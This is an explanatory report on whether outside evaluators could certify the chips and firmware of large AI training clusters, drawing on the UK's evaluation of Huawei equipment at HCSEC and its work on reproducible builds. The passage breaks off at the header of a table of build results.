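# Can outside evaluators certify the hardware and firmware integrity of AI training clusters?

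## What is in a training cluster, and what a certificate of integrity would say

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the numbers that make up an AI model. The cluster has hardware and firmware integrity if its chips, and the low-level software that starts and controls them, are what their suppliers and owners claim. Outside evaluators are people or organisations that check a system they neither make nor run. They could be government laboratories, commercial test houses or inspectors from another state. The other parties are the vendors, which design or supply the chips, servers and firmware, and the cluster operator, which runs the data centre.

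NIST, the US standards agency, treats the physical platform as the first layer of a computer's security, the one that lets people trust the controls above it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes that operators should be able to prove to third parties how a data centre is configured and what it is doing, perhaps one day under an international agreement. It describes the existing tools as a patchwork without the precise standards that a law or treaty would need.

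### The parts of a cluster

Most of the arithmetic in training happens in accelerators, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The largest sites now hold hundreds of thousands of them. One is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, quotes a SpaceX securities filing that lists about 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 processors in a first phase, 110,000 of the newer GB300 in a second, and at least 220,000 more GB300s in a third, for a total of at least 440,000. These are the company's own figures. Epoch AI compared them with satellite images of the cooling and power equipment and concluded that the third phase was in place by June 2026.

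An evaluator would have to settle which machines a certificate covers before testing any of them, because a cluster and a site can have different boundaries. One facility may run many jobs at once or divide its machines among several users, according to a note in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that some clusters with more than 100,000 accelerators now extend beyond one data centre. The list of covered machines may also soon be out of date. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI planned in September to add another 660,000 GPUs across the company by the end of the year, which would bring its total close to 1.44 million, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI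 to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

The machines stand in racks. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators and 36 host processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and feed work to the accelerators. Fast memory sits beside each accelerator. Network cards connect the servers to the rest of the cluster, and some of these cards, which NVIDIA calls data processing units, are small computers themselves. One set of switches connects the accelerators within a rack, and another connects the racks. NVIDIA counts 1,296 chips in the rack, or 18 per accelerator, including only its own chips and the accelerators' memory. A site with 440,000 accelerators of this type would have nearly eight million such chips, not counting the drives and power supplies.

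Each server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor, restart and update the server remotely. The BMC matters to an evaluator because whoever controls it may be able to change what the rest of the server runs. Other controllers manage the power shelves in the racks and the pumps, fans and chillers that cool the chips.

Many of these parts carry firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. In release notes for a network card, NVIDIA (2024) compares firmware to an operating system for the device and says it may be stored in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite, or in flash memory, where an update can replace it. NVIDIA's *Version 25.11.1*, a release for the DGX B300 server, lists 20 firmware entries, which the table groups.

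| Part of the server | What it does | Outside supplier named |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and the switch between them | Training arithmetic, and traffic among accelerators | None |
| BIOS | Starts the host processors | None |
| BMC and a second management controller on the GPU tray | Remote monitoring, restart and update | None |
| Root-of-trust chips and Trusted Platform Module | Check or record firmware at start-up; protect keys | None |
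| Programmable logic chips | Power sequencing and other board functions | None |
| PCIe switch | Connects components inside the server | Broadcom |
| Low-speed network card | Ordinary network connection | Intel |
| Solid-state drives | Storage | Micron, SK hynix |
| Power supplies | Electricity for the server | Delta, LiteON |

NVIDIA lists version numbers here but not who wrote the firmware. But suppliers usually write the firmware for their own parts, so an evaluator who wanted all the source code for this server model would probably have to approach at least seven companies. NVIDIA may also have bought some of the code that appears under its name from other companies.

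A full rack is similar. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents*, which covers a system built on the GB300, has separate packages for the compute trays and the switch trays, and lists power-shelf firmware for Delta and LiteON units. It does not list cooling plant, so the evaluator would need another supplier's records for that. Versions also change between releases. The B300 server's BMC firmware went from version 01.00.00 in release 25.11.1 to 01.01.44 in NVIDIA's list for release 26.07.1, and its BIOS went from 01.00.05 to 01.00.08. The later list has different BMC and BIOS versions for the GB200 and the GB300, the two families at Colossus 2. A certificate for such a site would have to name the version of each part for each family.

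### Source code, hashes and signatures

Programmers write firmware as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the machine runs. Reviewers prefer source code because a binary has lost most of the names, comments and structure that explain what a program is for. Vendors usually ship only the binary, so an evaluator who has read the source code still has to confirm that the binary inside the machine was compiled from it.

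The basic tool for comparing files is the hash, a short value of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) uses the field's term, "measurement", for taking a hash of firmware or settings in this way.

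A digital signature adds information about who approved the file. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. For a firmware file *m*, the vendor computes the hash *H(m)* and uses the private key to produce a signature *s*:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*)

A device that receives the file computes *H(m)* again for itself and accepts the file only if

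Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*) = true.

Altering the file changes its hash, and nobody can make a new valid signature without the private key. Secure boot checks the signature every time a device starts. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the manufacturer puts the public key in the device's read-only memory and signs each firmware release, and the device does not load anything that fails the check. In a chain of trust, each stage checks and measures the next before handing over control. Engineers call the first component the root of trust, because every later check depends on it behaving correctly. A root in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but it is also harder to repair if someone finds a mistake in it.

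People can easily read too much into these tools. A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's private key signed a file, but the file may still be full of bugs, or the key may have been stolen. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not whether either is any good. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security specifications, makes this point about its own technology. Its *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it can be traced to something real, such as an audit. The same limit applies to attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware it has loaded.

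### Where integrity can be lost

Many companies handle a chip before it is used for training. NVIDIA (2026) reported that more than 350 factories in 30 countries, along with hundreds of partner companies, are involved in producing its Vera Rubin systems.

Integrity problems can begin in design, when engineers draw up the circuit or write the firmware, often with blocks bought from other firms, or in fabrication, when a factory turns the design into silicon. A hardware trojan, meaning a deliberate malicious change to a chip's circuit, can enter at either stage, according to a 2020 survey of physical attacks in ACM Queue. The survey also covers counterfeit chips that replace genuine ones, and extra chips that somebody adds when a factory assembles the device. The best-known allegation of an added chip is a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story about data-centre motherboards, but the survey acknowledges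 that the story's events may not be verifiable. The story is weak evidence that such an attack has happened, though an inspection would still have to cover the possibility.

Somebody could also swap or alter equipment between the factory and the data centre. Ruiloba Portilla mentions one countermeasure, a server that will not start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. This protects the server during delivery but does not address anything done to it earlier.

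After installation, the risk comes from updates and daily operation. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad update can make an entire fleet unsafe, even if the hardware is trustworthy. Daily operation includes repairs, part swaps and settings changes. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), an account of how the company checks its own servers, describes creating a new list of a machine's expected hardware and firmware every time its intended configuration changes. An evaluator's list would go out of date just as quickly.

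Some of these losses of integrity are attacks, but many more are mistakes. Google attributes most failed checks in its data centres to bugs in software rollouts, while accepting that some might have a malicious cause. The distinction affects how much an outside evaluator can learn from a sample. An accidental flaw in a firmware version is normally in every copy of that version, so studying one copy can reveal it. Somebody who plants a flaw can put it in only a few machines that the evaluator is unlikely to open, and can make it look like an ordinary programming error. An attacker can also exploit an honest mistake as readily as a planted one. A certificate would do better to describe what the evaluator looked for and found than to judge anyone's intentions, which the evaluator can seldom establish.

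### Six claims a certificate might make

A certificate that declared a cluster "secure" or "trustworthy" would be close to useless, because nobody could tell which discovery would prove it wrong. Six narrower claims are easier to test:

1. The vendor built the firmware from the source code that the evaluator reviewed. The strongest evidence is binary equivalence, a demonstration that the reviewed source code builds to a binary equivalent to the one in use.
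2. That source code has no serious flaw that a review could find. The last five words matter, since no review of a large program finds everything.
3. The chips match their design. To check this an evaluator needs a golden reference, meaning a trusted chip or design file against which to compare a suspect one.
4. The machines run the firmware in question. The evaluator must get a hash from inside each machine and compare it with a reference value, the expected fingerprint of the approved version.
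5. The machines that nobody tested are like the ones the evaluator did test. Someone who took apart 1,000 of the accelerators at Colossus 2 would have examined about 0.2% of them.
6. All of this stays true after the visit, through every update, repair and expansion.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. A laboratory might review good source code that doesn't match the binary installed in the cluster. A cluster might run the approved firmware on altered chips, or pass every test and receive a bad update the next day.

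Two gaps remain even if all six claims are true. A chip can match a design that already contains a malicious circuit, so the comparison is only as reliable as the reference design. The claims also don't cover what the operator does with the machines. Aarne's proposal also covers the model a cluster is running and the safeguards around it. Integrity comes first in that proposal because reports about the cluster's work are only as reliable as the chips and firmware that produce them.

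### Three adversaries

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on whom they suspect. Evidence that works well against an outside attacker can be worthless against a vendor or the cluster operator.

If the attacker is an outsider, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that has got into the supply chain, the vendor and operator are victims. The evaluator can then rely on their help, including design files, purchase records, logs, and staff who know the building. Google's system fits this case. Before a server gets any work, a scheduling program collects signed measurements from each of the server's roots of trust and compares them with a policy, a signed list of the hardware and firmware that Google expects in that machine. Google writes the policy itself, which makes sense as a defence against intruders because Google knows better than anyone what it meant to install.

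The evaluator is in a much weaker position if the vendor is the suspect. The vendor writes the firmware, holds the signing key, supplies the design files and vouches for the identity of its devices. In Google's design, the certificates that authenticate a root of trust lead back to that component's manufacturer. A dishonest manufacturer could sign malicious firmware and every check would pass. The evaluator would need the source code, an independent way to build the binary from it, and physical inspection against a reference that the vendor could not have altered. The UK faced a version of this problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 to evaluate it. A cluster operator may be a useful ally because it has its own reasons to want trustworthy equipment.

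An operator under suspicion has different advantages, because it controls physical access, the network, the BMCs and which machines the evaluator sees. Customers already have some reason to care, because Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, which neither of them owns. The vendor's keys help against a dishonest operator because they let an evaluator check a device's report without trusting the operator. The Trusted Computing Group argues that collusion is less likely when the vendor and the operator are separate companies, and adds that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. When one company designs the accelerator and runs the data centre, the evaluator can no longer use the vendor's keys as an independent check on the operator.

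A government may be able to compel either company. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that if a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, a hash alone gives the customer no meaningful protection. It suggests that operators publish the binaries they deploy and record them in a log that nobody can alter undetected. This makes a malicious version harder to hide, but someone still has to inspect the binaries.

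Certification is hardest when two governments distrust each other and each other's companies. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way to verify AI agreements between countries such as the United States and China without certifying the chips. It relies on repeating computations, cross-checking the results, and physical monitoring, and the only parts both sides must trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect. Ruiloba Portilla also lists untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for schemes that depend on security features inside the accelerator. If that is right, a certificate of integrity is most likely to work where the evaluator can trust the vendor or the operator, and would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals who trust neither.

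### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors have long had to sign statements they cannot prove outright, and they have settled terms for how sure they are. The main international standard for work outside financial audits is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It starts from "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information under review contains a material misstatement. A misstatement may be intentional or unintentional, so the term covers planted changes as well as honest mistakes.

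In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level in the circumstances and gives a positive opinion. For a cluster, this might read "In our opinion, the machines at this site run the firmware versions listed." In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk and states the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing in the procedures we performed led us to believe that the machines run anything other than the listed firmware versions." The standard still requires this lower level of assurance to be meaningful, which means it must raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. The standard attaches no percentage to either level, and neither is a guarantee.

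Both levels depend on evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning its quality is good enough. At a site with hundreds of thousands of machines, an evaluator could collect an enormous number of signed firmware reports in an afternoon, but the quantity would not make them appropriate evidence if the suspect is the company that made the signing component.

Under the standard, a practitioner who cannot get the evidence qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws where the law permits, depending on how serious the gap is. Few auditors could judge a chip or a BMC, so most would have to rely on outside specialists. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on using such experts, with effect from 15 December 2026.

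"Limited assurance" has a second meaning, which comes from the Huawei case. From 2018, the Oversight Board that reported on HCSEC used the phrase to mean that it was not confident enough to say the risks were sufficiently mitigated. An auditor who gives limited assurance has chosen a lighter examination in advance and completed it without finding a reason for alarm. The Board had less assurance than it needed, which in auditing terms is closer to a qualified conclusion.

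## Getting independent access: how the UK evaluated Huawei

Evaluators can't test anything until someone gives them the code and equipment. The UK's arrangement with Huawei is the best-documented public example of how this can work. Huawei owned and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and employed all its staff, so HCSEC was not an outside evaluator on a strict definition. But British intelligence officials approved its programme of work, vetted its staff and, from 2014, led the hiring of its senior managers.

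### Why Huawei agreed to a laboratory

BT, which runs much of the UK's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade. According to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the UK's intelligence agencies, officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006. In 2008 MI5 told the committee that the Chinese state could in theory exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network. BT had its own safeguards, but other operators were buying from Huawei too. In 2010 the government suggested that Huawei set up an evaluation centre, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury that November.

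The government wanted to reduce risk, not to obtain a certificate. The Cabinet Office told the committee that the aim was to bring the risk of using Huawei equipment down to about that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including large American ones. HCSEC was one of four protections, along with network designs that limited what Huawei's equipment could reach, terms in the telecoms operators' contracts, and technical work by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. Using HCSEC was voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five operators that bought from Huawei used it.

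The committee thought Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a good record in the UK would help it win over other governments. But HCSEC needed the code for each product and for the platform underneath, and Huawei did not release both until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened.

In the deliveries that followed, Huawei's headquarters sent Banbury only part of its source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei sent the code for the same products again in 2017, and HCSEC found more code in every new package. Evaluators who cannot build the working product from the code they receive may never notice that some is missing.

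### Who worked there and what they produced

HCSEC's staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance the UK requires for its intelligence officers. Vetting usually took about six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) says that staff also had to be UK nationals and that some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. The Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) records 359 applications between April and December 2015, which led to 12 offers and nine acceptances, though one of the nine dropped out before starting.

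Three recruits failed vetting in 2017, and HCSEC removed them. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that one more had failed in 2018. None failed in 2019 or 2020. The vetting evidently screened people out, but only after they had started work in the building. The Board considered the risk small because all four had worked under supervision.

HCSEC moved to a larger building in late 2018. The UK government's security teams approved the building, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. It had room for working copies of several telecoms operators' networks at once. Staff could do most of the sensitive work only on site, which became a problem during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

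HCSEC did two main kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, analysts tested one Huawei product by itself, largely with automated tools, some of which HCSEC had written for Huawei's code. In a solution evaluation, which took much longer, HCSEC rebuilt part of a telecoms operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. The table gives the yearly totals from the Board's reports.

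| Year | Staff | Product evaluations completed | Solution evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2017 | Not stated | 27 | 3 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

Most of the growth was in the quicker kind of evaluation. The number of solution evaluations hardly changed, even though the staff grew by more than half. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that took over responsibility for HCSEC, wanted a product evaluation of every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, and HCSEC generally managed this. Two years would be far too long for a training cluster, where firmware changes much more often.

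HCSEC, the NCSC and the telecoms operators set priorities together, and one of the NCSC's technical directors approved the final programme. They ranked equipment by how widely the UK used it, how much damage a compromise would do and how easily an attacker could reach it. They rated the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network as a particularly high risk.

HCSEC could not stop anyone from using a product. One telecoms operator deployed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could assess. The operator had not upgraded by the time of the 2018 report.

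### The case against a laboratory the vendor pays for

The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran HCSEC, and learned otherwise only when it asked. It objected to the risks of "Huawei effectively policing themselves" and recommended that GCHQ employ HCSEC's staff.

GCHQ defended the arrangement. HCSEC's director had spent 40 years at GCHQ and controlled the centre's budget and hiring, which GCHQ said left Huawei's managers in China with minimal influence over the staff. GCHQ also argued that company employees could get more flaws fixed because they could use Huawei's internal defect database, which outsiders almost never see. It said independent evaluators such as EWA Canada had too little influence over a large company. The Intelligence and Security Committee disagreed, replying that better engineering gives no extra protection against a deliberately planted weakness.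 It also pointed out that GCHQ had compared HCSEC with private contractors, when the obvious comparison was with GCHQ itself.

The government responded in July 2013 by promising a review of HCSEC. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (December 2013) concluded that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees, mainly to preserve their access. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate outsiders' access to the code. The review also raised the concern that taxpayers could become liable if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers.

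The point about non-disclosure agreements is the best argument for having the vendor employ the evaluators, because it concerns whether they can see the code at all. The review also called Huawei's cooperation exemplary after some early problems. That may have been generous, given the incomplete code deliveries that came to light a few years later.

To address the worry about self-policing, the review proposed an Oversight Board, a yearly audit of HCSEC's independence, and a leading role for GCHQ in choosing senior staff.

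### The Oversight Board

The Board first met in 2014, chaired by Ciaran Martin of GCHQ, with Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, as his deputy. It had 11 members in its first year: six government officials, two executives from BT and Vodafone, and three Huawei employees, including HCSEC's director. The members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if they disagreed. The Board reported each year to the National Security Adviser, who passed the report to the National Security Council and Parliament's intelligence committee. The government also published it.

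Having Huawei on the HCSEC Oversight Board does not seem to have prevented criticism. The Board's members unanimously agreed on the 2018 report, which gave only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, and on the harsher report that followed. Consensus may still have softened the wording, but outsiders cannot tell. The Board acknowledged that it took account of Huawei's objections when the company considered something commercially sensitive, provided the Board could still report on risks to the UK.

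Huawei also kept a veto over who ran the laboratory. When HCSEC needed a new director in 2014, Huawei drafted the job description and GCHQ agreed to it. A panel of two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed the candidates, and their choice had to be unanimous. They picked David Pollington from Microsoft, who travelled to Shenzhen for Huawei to ratify the appointment.

The order in which parties learn of a flaw matters because a hostile vendor could exploit it before its customers knew. From 2012, HCSEC sent its findings simultaneously to GCHQ (later the NCSC), the affected telecoms operators and Huawei's headquarters. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes an exception for flaws of national significance, which allowed HCSEC to withhold full details from Huawei while the UK protected itself. HCSEC did this in 2019. That same year, auditors found three cases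 in which Huawei received reports before the NCSC or the telecoms operators. All three concerned low-impact problems, and HCSEC changed its software to prevent this from happening again.

### What Ernst & Young checked

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited HCSEC every year, using the ISAE 3000 standard and staff with Developed Vetting security clearance. The government paid for the audits, although the Board's rules gave Huawei's deputy chair a say in choosing the auditor. The auditors asked whether HCSEC could work without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. They examined its budget, staffing, purchasing and evaluation plans, the help it received from Huawei, and how it reported its findings.

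The Board agreed to leave a good deal out of the audit. The auditors did not assess the competence of HCSEC's staff or the quality of its tests, which the NCSC reviewed separately. They did not check who could enter the building or get into its computer systems. They also did not give an opinion on whether it was sensible to have the laboratory inside Huawei, which was the question that had troubled Parliament.

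Within those limits, the auditors found problems, most of which they or the Board rated as minor. In the first audit, covering 2014, the auditors found that four people had been working at HCSEC before their clearance came through. They also found that Huawei UK's senior managers had been calculating the staff's annual bonuses and telling HCSEC's managers only afterwards. This seems to conflict with GCHQ's claim to Parliament that HCSEC managed its technical staff entirely by itself. HCSEC's managers agreed to review the bonuses in future.

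Late deliveries were the most persistent finding. Huawei had 12 weeks to supply hardware HCSEC requested and 30 days to supply source code. In 2019 it missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the late software deliveries delayed a review. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The Board was satisfied that the 2020 delays had not affected HCSEC's work, but HCSEC did fewer evaluations that year because of the pandemic.

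Two other events in 2020 were more worrying. HCSEC's director had power over money, staff and purchasing only through a letter of authority from Huawei, which lapsed on 20 December. Huawei later issued a new one. The Board also reported that a "contractual matter", connected with uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill, had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of which products HCSEC analysed. The Board insisted that no contract or negotiation should limit that choice. This was arguably a more serious loss of independence than anything the auditors found, because evaluators who cannot choose which products to examine are poorly placed to vouch for the ones they haven't examined.

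For 2019, Ernst & Young concluded that HCSEC's controls were good enough to provide reasonable assurance of its independence. The Board, reporting on the same year, gave only limited assurance that the UK could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. These findings are compatible because the auditors were judging the laboratory, not the equipment. If anything, the auditors' finding makes the Board's more believable. But anyone who read only the auditors' conclusion might have thought that the equipment had passed.

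After receiving limited assurance in 2019, Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding problems showed the system was working. The Board made the same point a year later. Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, pointed out that no other vendor had opened its source code to such a demanding review, and claimed that the Board's report proved that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors. HCSEC could not have established that there were none. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects HCSEC found, but that judgement does not cover anything HCSEC might have missed.

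### Source code on other terms

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, offers more limited access. In 2018 it opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich, the first of several, where governments and business customers can read its source code, software updates and threat-detection rules. Visitors can also ask to rebuild the code and compare the result with the product on sale, which could expose a crude deception. But visitors have only temporary access on the company's premises, whereas HCSEC's analysts held the code permanently, developed their own tools over several years and tested the equipment in copies of real networks.

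Canada relied more on commercial laboratories. In 2013 its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, began a review programme that kept Huawei's equipment out of the most sensitive parts of Canadian networks. Independent laboratories tested the equipment that telecoms operators wanted to use in other parts. This meant Huawei did not employ the people examining its equipment, but GCHQ's complaint about EWA Canada suggests that an outside laboratory may have little power to get the flaws it reports fixed.

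### Access to a training cluster

Someone evaluating a training cluster would need most of the access HCSEC had, but from more companies. Huawei's consent alone let HCSEC read nearly everything it wanted to. A single server contains firmware from several companies, so an evaluator employed by NVIDIA would not automatically be able to read Broadcom's or Micron's code. Each supplier would have to agree to share its code, or a government would have to compel it to.

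Hardware would be a bigger part of a cluster evaluator's job than it was of HCSEC's. HCSEC was mainly a software laboratory, though when Huawei began replacing American components in its products, the NCSC expected that the centre would need to do much more hardware analysis. HCSEC also asked Huawei for the equipment it tested, which is a poor way to catch a dishonest vendor because the vendor could send a clean unit. A cluster evaluator should be able to take machines from the data centre and see the design files for their chips.

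Deadlines would have to be shorter too. Epoch AI found that the largest site doubles in capacity every seven months. At that rate, it grows by almost a third in 12 weeks, the time Huawei was given to deliver a piece of hardware.

The UK's telecoms operators cooperated with HCSEC. They wanted to know about flaws, and they supplied the settings of their own networks. An evaluator who suspects the cluster operator could not count on such cooperation. The evaluator would need the right to enter the building, choose which racks to inspect, connect to the BMCs, and read the records of repairs and replaced parts. They would also have to reconsider who hears about flaws first, because an operator with something to hide could use an early warning to remove the evidence.

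These rights should not depend on a letter that a company has to renew each year, or on a contract that can limit what the evaluator chooses to test. The evaluator's budget needs similar protection if a vendor is paying.

Staffing would be hardest for inspectors from another state. Huawei let people with British security clearances hold its source code in a British building, an unusual concession for a Chinese company, because it wanted to win business in the UK and elsewhere. A vendor that already has more orders than it can fill would have much less reason to agree, and its government might forbid it.

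## Checking that the reviewed source code is what runs

HCSEC's analysts read source code in Banbury, but the UK's telephone networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. The analysts couldn't apply their findings to a deployed device until somebody showed that its binary was compiled from the files they had read. A dishonest vendor could hand over clean source code and ship a binary compiled from something else, and an honest vendor could cause the same mismatch by accidentally sending an old version or leaving out a folder.

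### How a reproducible build works

The most convincing way to make the link is for the evaluator to repeat the vendor's build and get the same file. Reproducible Builds (2017), a collaboration among open-source developers, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate every output file bit for bit. An evaluator would go about it like this:

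1. Agree the inputs with the vendor: the exact source code, every outside library it uses, the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and all their settings.
2. Build the binary on machines that the vendor does not control, while the vendor builds it separately on its own.
3. Compute the hash of each result.
4. Compare those hashes with each other and with the hash of the file in the device.

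The link holds if

*H*(evaluator's binary) = *H*(vendor's released binary) = *H*(binary in the device).

The first equality gives the evaluator a reference value that doesn't depend on trusting the vendor. Checking the second requires getting a trustworthy hash from a running machine, which is a separate problem.

Agreeing on the build inputs is difficult. *Reproducing Go binaries byte-by-byte*, a guide for Go programmers, lists the source code, the outside libraries, the compiler version and the names of the folders on the programmer's computer. The compiler copies the folder names into the binary to help with debugging, so building the same code in a different folder can produce a different hash.

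Timestamps cause even more trouble. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Huawei, where most of its authors worked, dealt with them. Its example is a three-step build that writes the current date and time into a text file, compiles a short program that displays its own compilation time, and packs both files into an archive with another timestamp. If an evaluator repeats this build a few seconds after the vendor, all three files differ from the vendor's, even though the source code is the same. Comparing hashes then can't distinguish a new timestamp from a planted backdoor, because both produce a mismatch.

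The Huawei team's solution was to intercept each build tool's request for the time and always return 8:30:18 on 11 July 2020. This can cause problems for builds that name their temporary files after the current time, because each new file overwrites the last one.

A compiler can also be non-deterministic, producing different output from the same input. Shi and colleagues found that a compiler from Wind River, a company that makes software for embedded devices, gave its temporary files random names and copied those names into the finished binary. A setting that kept the names constant solved this. Other mismatches came from the order in which a computer listed the files in a folder, or from variables that programmers had forgotten to give a starting value.

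### Why "equivalent" is weaker than "identical"

Some differences cannot be removed. For example, a vendor's release normally includes a digital signature, which an evaluator cannot recreate without the vendor's private key. Huawei's engineers therefore allowed the vendor to explain a difference instead of removing it or controlling its cause. The vendor records where the two files differ, why they differ and why it left the difference in place. The build passes if an auditor can reproduce the difference and agrees with the explanation.

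The UK accepted this standard. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the goal as a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" the one Huawei released.

A computer can check whether two files are identical, but calling them equivalent relies on someone's judgement that the remaining differences are harmless. That judgement is easy enough for a signature, which sits in a known place and which the evaluator can remove before comparing the rest. It is much harder when the differences are spread through the program itself, where changing a few bytes might be enough to disable a password check.

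An evaluator also cannot treat every mismatch as an attack. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) compared binaries that different companies had built from the same source code, using popular open-source Java components that Google, Oracle and Red Hat each rebuild and publish. The binaries often differed. The researchers stress that a difference does not necessarily mean tampering, and that other methods can often still show that two binaries are equivalent, such as converting both into readable instructions and comparing those.

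### Huawei's builds, 2011 to 2021

HCSEC first tried to match a Huawei binary to source code in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board later attributed the failure to incomplete code deliveries. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the source code for the features that UK telecoms operators had bought. This seems more like routine practice than deception, but it had much the same effect on the evaluation, because HCSEC spent years reviewing code without being able to show that it was complete.

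In May 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board described binary equivalence as a key capability for long-term assurance and considered HCSEC's early work on it promising. HCSEC had not yet matched a single product's binaries to its source code. The Board nevertheless assured the National Security Adviser that the UK was sufficiently mitigating the risks from Huawei's equipment. That assurance looks too generous in hindsight, because two years later the Board cited the missing link between source code and binaries as a reason for offering only limited assurance.

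Huawei promised in December 2016 to deliver its full source code, its build environments and binary equivalence for all products. It delivered the source code quickly, and finished resending it three months before the agreed deadline of December 2017.

Matching the binaries went less well. The NCSC and HCSEC asked Huawei to analyse four pilot products from different parts of the company. The underlying problem in all four was that Huawei could not repeat its own builds. After much work on both sides, one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, could be built repeatably from source code to the released version. In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to deploy that version and Huawei to finish the other three within months. It hoped every Huawei product in the UK would follow by mid-2020.

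None of the operators could use the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The only binary HCSEC had verified was therefore not in use. Huawei had delivered builds of the other three pilot products (4G radio, mobile core networks and optical transmission), but HCSEC had not finished checking them by the end of 2018.

The Board's 2019 report blamed poor configuration management, which means keeping track of the code, tools and settings that go into each version of a product. Huawei compiled its products in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. HCSEC found that many of these still held source code and leftovers from earlier builds when a new build started. Some tools appeared several times in one environment, and others were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Some tools compiled the same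 code differently each time, or changed how they optimised it according to a setting on the machine. In the source code, components with the same version number differed significantly, and some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

The British government first demanded proper configuration management from Huawei in 2010. HCSEC described many of these defects in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings. By 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board had limited confidence that Huawei itself could work out what was in a given build. The Board thought it "unclear whether there is any utility in continuing" with binary equivalence, and HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch.

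A vendor that does not know what went into its own binary cannot help an evaluator find out. A planted change would also be hard to notice, because every build already differs in unexplained ways.

The programme continued, and HCSEC had verified eight product builds by the time of its Oversight Board's 2020 report. These seem to be the eight described by Shi and colleagues, who report that auditors checked three large systems, one of them in versions for two platforms, and four other systems. The table gives the results for the three large systems, from two consecutive builds before the engineers applied their method and two after.

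| System | Files that matched before | Files that matched after | Differences explained instead |
|---|---|---|---|
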